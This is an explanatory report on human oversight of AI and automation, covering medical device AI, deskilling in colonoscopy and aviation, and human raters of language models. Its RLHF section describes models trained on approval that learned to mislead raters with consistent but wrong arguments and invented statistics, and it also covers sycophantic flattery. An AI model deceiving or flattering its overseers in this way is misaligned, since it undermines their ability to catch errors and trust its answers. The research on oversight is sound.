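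In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, TÜV-Verband warned in September 2026 that the Commission's proposed reform of EU medical device law would move medical devices out of the Act's main rules and into a part where the oversight duty no longer applies directly. TÜV-Verband is a German association that represents testing companies, which have a commercial interest in strict testing rules. The reform is not yet law, but on 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements for medical devices that use AI, Calea Europeană reports in *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants the Commission to write separate rules for these devices, and it wants medical institutions to have rules on human oversight of the riskiest ones.

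### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies of this kind in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms, because an agency can point to the human overseer as proof of safety and blame that person when something goes wrong.

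His alternative is to make the institution responsible. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, before putting it into use. The public could then review the plan and reject it. A hospital could, for example, give its own doctors recordings with known AI errors and measure how many of the errors they catch.

The heart-sound experiment partly supports his first criticism. Most participants did not notice the AI's decline, though the duty to detect anomalies seems to require this. But participants caught more than half of the errors in the last block and were more accurate than the AI in the three later blocks, so human oversight had some value. The experiment does not address his second criticism, which is about how institutions behave.

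Green's remedy would not solve the problem of gradual decline by itself, because someone would still have to keep measuring performance after approval. A hospital might test the AI and its doctors carefully in January, approve both, and not know that the AI had got worse by June.

### How many patients it takes to notice

Schlicker and colleagues propose that hospitals and developers share this work, because they can follow a system's performance over far more patients than one doctor sees. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish the radiologist who corrects an error in one patient's report from the developer or safety officer who looks at results over days or weeks and can have the system retrained. The AI Act already requires developers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, and the Commission must publish guidance on their monitoring plans by 2 September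 2027.

A worked example shows how much the number of patients matters. Suppose that a heart-sound AI falls from 90% to 80% reliability, and that someone checks its results against ultrasound scans that settle the diagnosis. The checker wants at least an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. A standard formula gives the number of checked cases:

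n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The values 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detection. The square roots measure how much results vary by chance before and after the fall in reliability. In practice, the checker could collect 70 cases and raise the alarm if the AI got 12 or more wrong. An AI that is 90% reliable would set off this alarm about 4% of the time, and one that is 80% reliable about 77% of the time.

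Now suppose that each doctor uses the AI on ten patients a week, and that two of the ten later have an ultrasound scan. A hospital with 50 such doctors has 500 AI results a week, of which it can check 100. The table compares how long a doctor and the hospital would need:

| What changes | Cases needed | One doctor | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI falls from 90% to 80%, checked against scans | About 70 scanned patients | 35 weeks | Under a week |
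| AI falls from 90% to 80%, no scans | About 530 patients | About a year | About a week |
| AI falls from 90% to 88%, checked against scans | About 1,470 scanned patients | About 14 years | About 15 weeks |

The second row is for someone who can only count how often the doctor and the AI disagree. If the doctor is right 75% of the time, as in the earlier example, the fall in the AI's accuracy raises the disagreement rate only from 30% to 35%. A doctor would have to keep a careful record for a year to be reasonably sure of such a small change. The participants in the heart-sound experiment faced larger falls, but they had just ten recordings at each level of accuracy and no scans.

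Cognitive forcing might be more useful to a supervisor checking the AI for faults than it was to the participants themselves. Disagreements with the AI are informative only if doctors record their own judgement before they see its recommendation, since otherwise they may copy it. The 24 people who judged first made 240 unaided judgements in each block. If they were right 75% of the time, about 72 of these would have conflicted with the AI's recommendations in the first block and about 108 in the second. A supervisor who could see all the answers could have suspected a problem after 20 recordings, although the evidence would be weaker than these totals suggest because everyone heard the same recordings. Disagreements could also rise because the doctors' own skill had declined after long use of the AI.

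Doctors mostly order scans for patients whose hearts sound abnormal, so a patient whose murmur both the doctor and the AI missed would rarely be scanned. To find such errors, a hospital would have to pay to scan a random sample of patients whose results seemed normal. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each check had a 4% chance of a false alarm, weekly checks would produce about two a year even if the AI had not changed.

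A cheaper method needs no scans. Schlicker and colleagues mention tools that track how common a condition seems to be and how results are distributed among groups of patients. If an AI that normally calls 20% of recordings abnormal suddenly calls only 5% abnormal, it has probably started to miss murmurs. But this method would have failed in their experiment, where the AI called 60%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the recordings abnormal in the four blocks. In the last block, the AI got every recording wrong, but half of the recordings were abnormal, so the share it called abnormal was still correct.

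## Colonoscopy and the loss of unaided skill

A hospital can use its doctors' judgements to check an AI only as long as the doctors judge well without it. Bainbridge predicted that people would lose this kind of ability once a machine did the work for them. Researchers often run this loss together with two other effects that can also let a machine's errors through:

| Effect | Example | How to test for it |
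|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | A doctor who used to find small growths unaided no longer does | Test the same people unaided before and after a period with the machine |
| Never acquiring it | A trainee who has always had the machine never learns to find them | Compare the unaided performance of people who learned with and without the machine |
| Keeping it but not using it | A doctor who could find a growth overlooks it because the machine did not mark it | Give the same people the same cases with the machine on and off |

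Unaided practice might restore a lost skill, but it would do little for someone who still has the skill and isn't using it.

### Nineteen doctors in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large intestine for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. If it fails to mark an adenoma, the doctor can notice the error only by spotting the growth unaided.

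In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. They compared unaided examinations from the three months or so before the introduction with those on AI-off days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

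The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer:

| Examinations | Number | At least one found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. The Hospitalist quoted the researchers as saying it "points to a genuine change in behavior".

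The rate with AI on was also lower than the unaided rate had been a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suspect that randomised trials overstate the software's benefit, which a summary of 20 such trials put at 8.1 percentage points. If doctors in a trial use AI for some patients and not others, their unaided work may already be worse than before they had the software.

### Other changes that winter

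A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed at the same time. The adenoma detection rate is especially hard to interpret because it depends on the patients as well as the doctor. Suppose that 40% of patients have an adenoma and that doctors find one in 71% of those patients, which gives a rate of 28.4%. The rate would drop to 22.4% if doctors found one in only 56% of those patients, or if they still succeeded 71% of the time but only 31.5% of patients had an adenoma.

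The mix of patients probably did change, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload might explain the fall.

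Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the introduction of AI. However, they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. The low rate on AI-on days could mean that the winter's patients had fewer adenomas, or that the doctors had lost some skill and the software made up for only part of the loss. The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, which could have shown whether rates fell that winter anyway.

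The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors. Among the 14 men it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which is well within chance. The women did about a quarter of the examinations but accounted for roughly two thirds of the overall fall. The centres with the highest rates at the start also fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

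It is unclear how much harm the fall did. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, after as before (0.063 per examination, compared with 0.062), but these were too rare for a precise comparison.

In December 2025, the journal printed letters about the study. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the result but called it "skill reallocation". They argued that doctors who can rely on software to spot growths may practise spotting them less and pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They considered this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors were more cautious than they had been in August. They called their work "hypothesis-generating" and said the field needed better studies to find out whether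 the effect was real.

### A Norwegian study with a different result

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

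| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100–1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group did measurably worse after they stopped using the software than before they started. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower afterward than before, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A loss as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely in this group.

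These results do not rule out deskilling, though. The software did not help the experienced doctors when it was on, so they may never have relied on it. An average of about 17 months passed between the first and last phases for the inexperienced doctors, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

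The timing of the tests may explain the difference between the two countries. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after the software is removed. That would fit a change of habit better than a loss of ability. A doctor used to waiting for the software to mark growths may search less carefully on a day without it, then recover after a few weeks.

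### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

Airline pilots have used automation for much longer than these doctors. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from one point on the route to the next.

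The pilots still controlled the aircraft fairly well. During the arrival phase, they missed one of 48 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet with the autopilot on, and five of 48 when they flew entirely by hand. They strayed off course once in 48 attempts by hand. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all these aids off.

The pilots had more trouble navigating without the computer. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach if they could not land, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six then flew the wrong heading. They could still operate the old radio navigation equipment, but they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Only one pilot made none of the navigation errors that the researchers counted.

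Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that normally warns pilots of such failures:

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Pilot's heading indicator was off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
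| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The pilots noticed 47 of the 48 failures, so their ability to see that something was wrong seemed intact, but they often failed to find the source and act in time. Correct altimeters were available elsewhere in the cockpit, but five pilots did not look at them, and all five strayed from their altitude. The airspeed failure was harder because the pilots had no reliable airspeed reading left for comparison.

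This pattern partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected manual control to fade with disuse. It agrees with a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, in which pilots who had not flown for four months kept their hand-eye skills but got much worse at procedures and mental calculation. Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so their experiment cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost. Some may never have been good at diagnosing odd readings.

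Pilots' attention may have affected how much skill they kept. The researchers asked them about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer navigated and 5% of the time when they navigated themselves. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). These pilots may have lost the skill because they had stopped following what the computer did, or they may have been less attentive people.

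### Programmers who learned with AI

The doctors in Poland and the pilots had learned their work before they relied on automation. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people who were learning something new. They gave 52 mostly junior software engineers two programming tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that helps a program handle several jobs at once. None of the engineers had used it before. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant, while the others had only web search and documentation, according to Engineer's Codex.

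Everyone then took a 14-question quiz. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the trial, reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would occur in only about one in 100 such trials. The AI group also finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which tested whether people could tell that code was wrong and why. This is probably because people without AI ran into three times as many errors during the tasks, according to The Decoder, and had to solve them. People with AI got less of the practice they would later need to find faults in the assistant's code. However, the quiz came straight after a short session, so the trial cannot show whether the AI group would have caught up after a few weeks of using Trio.

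How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But people chose how to use it, and those who asked why a piece of code works may have been keener learners who would perhaps have scored well without AI too.

Other trials show that AI does not always impede learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes Contractor and Reyes's trial of 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who used the assistant to explain concepts benefited most, while those who used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI improved performance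 at first but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

It is less clear whether AI keeps trainee doctors from learning. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that these doctors detected more adenomas with AI. It gives their later performance without AI as the priority for future research. The inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian study got no worse, but they might have improved more without AI, and the study had no group that trained without it over the same months.

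### Skills that people have but do not use

A person can pass a test of unaided skill and still miss the machine's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening specialists read 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the specialists found a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The same people read the same images both times, so they had the skill to find many of the cancers they missed with the AI. The set contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening would, and with only ten readers the exact figures are uncertain.

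Eye movements suggest how this happens in colonoscopy. In a letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was on. Levartovsky and Kopylov conclude that doctors look for the software's markings instead of searching for polyps. In the heart-sound experiment, too, doctors accepted many of the AI's errors when they had its advice, although their unaided accuracy stayed steady as the AI got worse.

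The format of the advice may also affect how much people rely on it. Nicolas Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. When the direct answers were later wrong, these people missed even obvious errors. His summary gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

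Even so, AI can improve the overall result while people use their own skill less. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. If readers missed some cancers because the AI had not marked them, it helped them find a larger number that they would otherwise have missed.

### Practice and tests without the machine

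The most common proposal is regular practice with the machine off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it for working doctors, and Levartovsky and Kopylov for trainees. Aviation has had a similar rule for decades, based on how fast different skills fade. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots may fly by sight without passengers after almost two years without flying, but may fly by instruments after a gap of only six months.

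The Polish study raises a problem for AI-off days that the letters did not discuss. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did 47% of the examinations in the study without it. Either they lost skill within three months anyway, in which case AI-off days are not enough to preserve it, or something other than lost skill probably caused most of the fall.

Practice also has to cover the right things. In the simulator, pilots who said that their airline's training included puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training repeats a few familiar failures. They recommend that pilots practice navigation and diagnosis more, which they could do on ordinary computers, and monitor the automation more closely during flights. But they doubt that people can keep paying attention to a system that rarely fails.

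Learners may do best by changing how they use AI. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who had the assistant write code and then checked that they understood it averaged 86% on the quiz, the highest score of any group, according to PPC Land. They took 24 minutes, about as long as people without AI. But they chose this method themselves, so a trial would have to assign it at random to show that it works for people who wouldn't choose it.

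Hospitals could also test unaided performance directly, and van de Sande and colleagues want them to audit work with and without AI separately. Sánchez notes, however, that nobody has yet validated audits of unaided skill as a safety measure. Such audits are slow if they rely on ordinary patients. By the formula used earlier for a failing heart-sound AI, a hospital would need about 330 unaided examinations to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one doctor's rate. The average doctor in the Polish study did 34 in the three months after AI arrived. At that pace, the audit would take more than two years.

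Testing doctors on recorded examinations with known adenomas would give an answer much sooner, although it would not show how well they steer the camera. The test should include recordings in which the software misses an adenoma, and doctors should watch some of these with the software on. A test with the software off would not reveal the kind of drop in detection that the breast-screening specialists showed when the AI was on.

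## Human raters checking the answers of language models

Companies that develop language models pay people to rate the models' answers, and use the ratings to train and test later versions. A rater who approves a wrong answer may make the model more likely to give similar answers to everyone who uses it, so the mistake could harm more people than a doctor overlooking an AI's error about one patient.

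The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or compare a model's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. This rewards any answer that raters approve of, including those with errors they didn't notice. If the developers test the finished model with the same kind of rater, they will see approval rise and may wrongly conclude that the answers have improved.

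Ratings can be unreliable even when no one has misled the raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two sets of ratings of the kind used in RLHF. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Judgments of harmfulness depend partly on values, so missed errors are easier to measure on questions with a known answer.

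### Training a model on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes its errors harder to catch. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The raters, 35 people hired through a freelancing site, could consult the passage but had only three minutes. Reading the whole passage, about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), would take roughly a quarter of an hour. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

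For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One learned from people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other from the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. These tests resembled how students had checked programs in a pilot study.

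| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters approved more answers after training, although the answers were hardly more often correct. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, the share of these errors that raters caught fell from 59% to 35%. Across all questions in that experiment, raters misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

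In the reading task, raters used the full three minutes with both models, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the raters had not become lazy. The errors had become less obvious. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start in favor of one option and end in favor of the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and some contained invented statistics that raters found convincing. The wrong programs were harder to read, so students relied on tests, and some programs passed every test a student wrote.

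### A failed replication

When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers instead, its answers misled raters far less often. This suggests the imperfect rewards caused the problem, but other researchers have since questioned how realistic the training was.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original paper's code and concluded that major bugs could explain much of its result. They fixed the bugs for one of the experiments and used a newer model. The model's accuracy then rose above 70%, and they no longer found that its rewards increased without a gain in accuracy.

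The retest concerned what a model learns during training, so it does not change the fact that raters accepted more of the wrong answers they saw. But it is a good reason not to treat the numbers in the table as the normal effect of RLHF. Chandna and colleagues accept the general point that training on approval can give a model an incentive to mislead.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters tended to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), reinforcement learning from human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%, but also made misleading language, such as unverified claims, more common. However,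 satisfaction scores do not show whether a careful checker would have noticed the misleading language.

### Different mistakes by people and models

Human raters who are less accurate than the model can still be useful if they get different questions wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items. For some items, raters judged whether a household robot should refuse a task or whether an AI's message was deceptive. Other items were about facts or cultural customs.

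Each item had a reference answer. The researchers chose sets of questions on which a screening model scored below 70%, so the results describe difficult cases rather than everyday use. Three people answered each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. The committees were right on 62.5% of items and the AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 65.3%. The four possible combinations were:

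| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew whether to believe the committee or the AI would be right 78.0% of the time. On clearly specified household tasks, the committees refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that the committees accepted.

A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, was more accurate than the committees overall, but the committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of questions. This weakens Bainbridge's argument that people cannot usefully check a machine that makes better decisions than they do.

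### Fewer corrections with AI help

To find out how much people contribute as checkers, Shi and colleagues calculated their accuracy on the items that the AI got wrong:

accuracy on the AI's errors = items where people are right and the AI is wrong ÷ all items where the AI is wrong

This is similar to a detection rate but not identical, because the unaided raters never saw the AI's answer, and someone who disagrees with a wrong answer may still choose another wrong one.

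The unaided committees scored 36.7% on the items Sonnet got wrong. Those items made up 34.7% of the total, so the committees could correct 0.347 × 0.367, or about 12.7% of all items. Other raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification. Their committees scored only 20.6% on Sonnet's errors, so they could correct 0.347 × 0.206, or about 7.1% of all items.

| Share of all items | Unaided | With the AI's suggestions |
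|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, committee right | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| AI right, committee right | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| Committee right in total | 62.5% | 61.7% |

Total accuracy hardly changed because people with suggestions did better on questions the AI got right. But more than two fifths of the possible corrections disappeared. A company that measured only total accuracy would not notice this loss.

In another version, Gemini divided each task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Total accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Raters often had little left to work out. On the cultural questions, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions.

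The suggestions could even steer people away from a right answer that was on the screen. In one item, an assistant gave a user a health statistic that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. The reference answer was that the second message was deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. Two of the three raters with suggestions chose "not deceptive", even though the list included the correct answer with a justification that mentioned the assumption about gender.

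This comparison is observational, so it does not prove that the AI's help caused the loss. Shi and colleagues ran the three versions as separate studies and could not confirm from their records that they had assigned people at random. Only 11 people judged the robot tasks unaided, compared with 21 who saw suggestions, so a few unusually careful or careless raters could have affected those results.

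The suggestions also came from models without web search, while the models whose errors the researchers counted could use it for the factual and cultural questions. On one set of factual questions, accuracy was 26.3 percentage points lower with Sonnet's suggestions than without. Some of the lost corrections may reflect poor suggestions rather than raters copying the errors being counted. But the loss also appeared when the researchers gave all eight sets of questions equal weight. This loss fits the earlier result for breast-screening specialists, who, when they could see an AI's prompts, found fewer of the cancers it had missed.

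### When explanations help a checker

An explanation could help a rater see why an answer is wrong, or make the wrong answer more persuasive. In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. That year, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

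In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, which might explain why explanations often fail to reduce overreliance. When the task was harder, people used the explanations and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. When the explanations were harder to understand, people accepted more wrong answers. A larger bonus for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

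An explanation therefore helps only if checking it takes less time than doing the task. Suppose that an AI is wrong 10% of the time, that accepting an error costs $10, and that answering a question unaided takes $2 worth of time. Accepting every answer costs an average of $1 per question, so redoing the work is not worthwhile. An explanation that exposes every error is worth reading if checking it takes 40 cents' worth of time, but not if it takes $1.50 worth, which is less than answering unaided but more than accepting every answer.

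The check must therefore also cost less than the errors it is likely to prevent. If the AI improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, accepting every answer costs an average of 10 cents per answer, and even the 40-cent check is no longer worthwhile. Paying people to monitor reliable systems is expensive for the same reason.

A quick check is useful only if it gives a different result when the answer is wrong. A rater can quickly read a confident argument, but this doesn't help if the model argues equally well for right and wrong answers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of help for raters with this problem in mind. The raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, and a separate fact-checking AI searched the web for evidence. The most informative comparison covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checking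 AI had low confidence.

Raters who saw only the AI's search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for unaided raters. When the AI's verdict was correct, this evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, raters with the evidence did about as well as unaided raters (64.0% compared with 61.5%).

Other raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. They reached 86% accuracy when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Search results and quotations probably helped because reading a quoted sentence is quicker than finding a relevant source. Raters who saw only this evidence still had to decide what it showed. Cognitive forcing similarly aims to make people judge for themselves.

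In a later round with more practised raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose to 82.7%, from 75.1% in the first round. On the low-confidence sentences, showing the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate than they were without help. A company that tests a rating tool on beginners may therefore need to test it again once they have more experience.

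*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people saw two possible answers with explanations. On questions where the AI had the least confidence, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. But their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI's suggestions were right and by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, when the suggestions were wrong. People seem to have gained mainly by adopting correct suggestions rather than catching errors.

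### AI critics and debates

An AI critic can make checking easier by pointing to a particular fault. If it reports that line 40 of a program fails when a list is empty, a programmer can test that case without reading the whole program. The best-known example is CriticGPT, which Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI presented in 2024. According to Shi and colleagues, individuals performed better with CriticGPT than without it, but no better than CriticGPT did alone.

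A person may still be useful for filtering out false alarms. A critic model that reports more problems also tends to report more that do not exist. In OpenAI's experiments, people working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone, but reported fewer false ones.

AI critics can also direct raters' attention to the wrong place. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that the latest language models drew most of their criticism of research papers from the appendices. Human reviewers weight the main text and appendix differently, although the comparison used human and AI reviews of different papers from different years. A rater who followed only the AI's comments might correct many small faults and miss a serious one.

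In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each model is meant to expose the other's errors, so that the person has to assess only the disputed points. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with judges who answered questions about a text they could not see, while the debating models could read and quote it. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

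The judges had a lot to gain from the debate because they lacked information that the debaters had. Shi and colleagues conclude from several experiments that debate helps mainly in this situation. Jain and colleagues tested a short version in which raters saw one argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. This made no measurable difference to raters' accuracy, whether the AI's original verdict was right or wrong, but it avoided the overreliance that appeared when people saw a single argument with its verdict. The raters could look up facts themselves and the models could not reply to each other, so the test does not rule out a benefit from longer debates on harder questions.

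### Choosing between the person and the AI

A company can send human raters only the answers that they are more likely than the AI to judge correctly, instead of helping them with every answer. Jain and colleagues did this with the fact-checking AI, which was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. They ran it up to 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the same verdict. When the confidence was 62% or lower, they used the majority verdict of human raters instead.

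People checked 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of unaided raters 71.3%. Combining the AI's judgments with the raters' raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%. When the raters also saw the search results and quotations, accuracy rose to 91.3%, which meant about 29% fewer errors than the AI made alone.

The reported accuracies imply that about 167 of the 1,918 final verdicts were wrong, and that about 125 of these were on sentences raters never saw because the AI was confident. More careful raters could not have corrected those errors. To find them, a company would have to send people some of the confident answers as well.

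Results on a wider range of tasks have been weaker:

| Experiment | AI alone | Best combination reported here |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, fact-checking | 87.7% | 91.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, varied questions | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues, safety-related questions | 67.0% | 68.0% |

The last row uses answers from unaided committees on the 3,163 items that Shi and colleagues kept for testing. Its result is one of their better ones. Across 260 combinations of question set, AI, type of help and measure of confidence, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below using whichever was more accurate, the person or the AI.

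The main difficulty is that AI can be confidently wrong. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On 39 unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts, so a rule based on consistency kept that answer instead of the human committee's correct one.

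Fact-checking may have worked better because Jain and colleagues trained an AI specifically for it, and its confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. People also remained fairly accurate on the sentences that were difficult for the AI. A company would need to check both conditions with its own questions and raters before relying on this method.

### Answers that raters could not have produced

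Raters may also have to judge answers that they could not produce themselves, however hard they tried. Xu and colleagues included questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic problems. The majority answer of their non-expert raters was right on 12.5% of the test questions from this collection, and the AI, GPT-5-mini, was right on 19.3%. More time or a larger bonus would probably not have helped raters who didn't understand the question.

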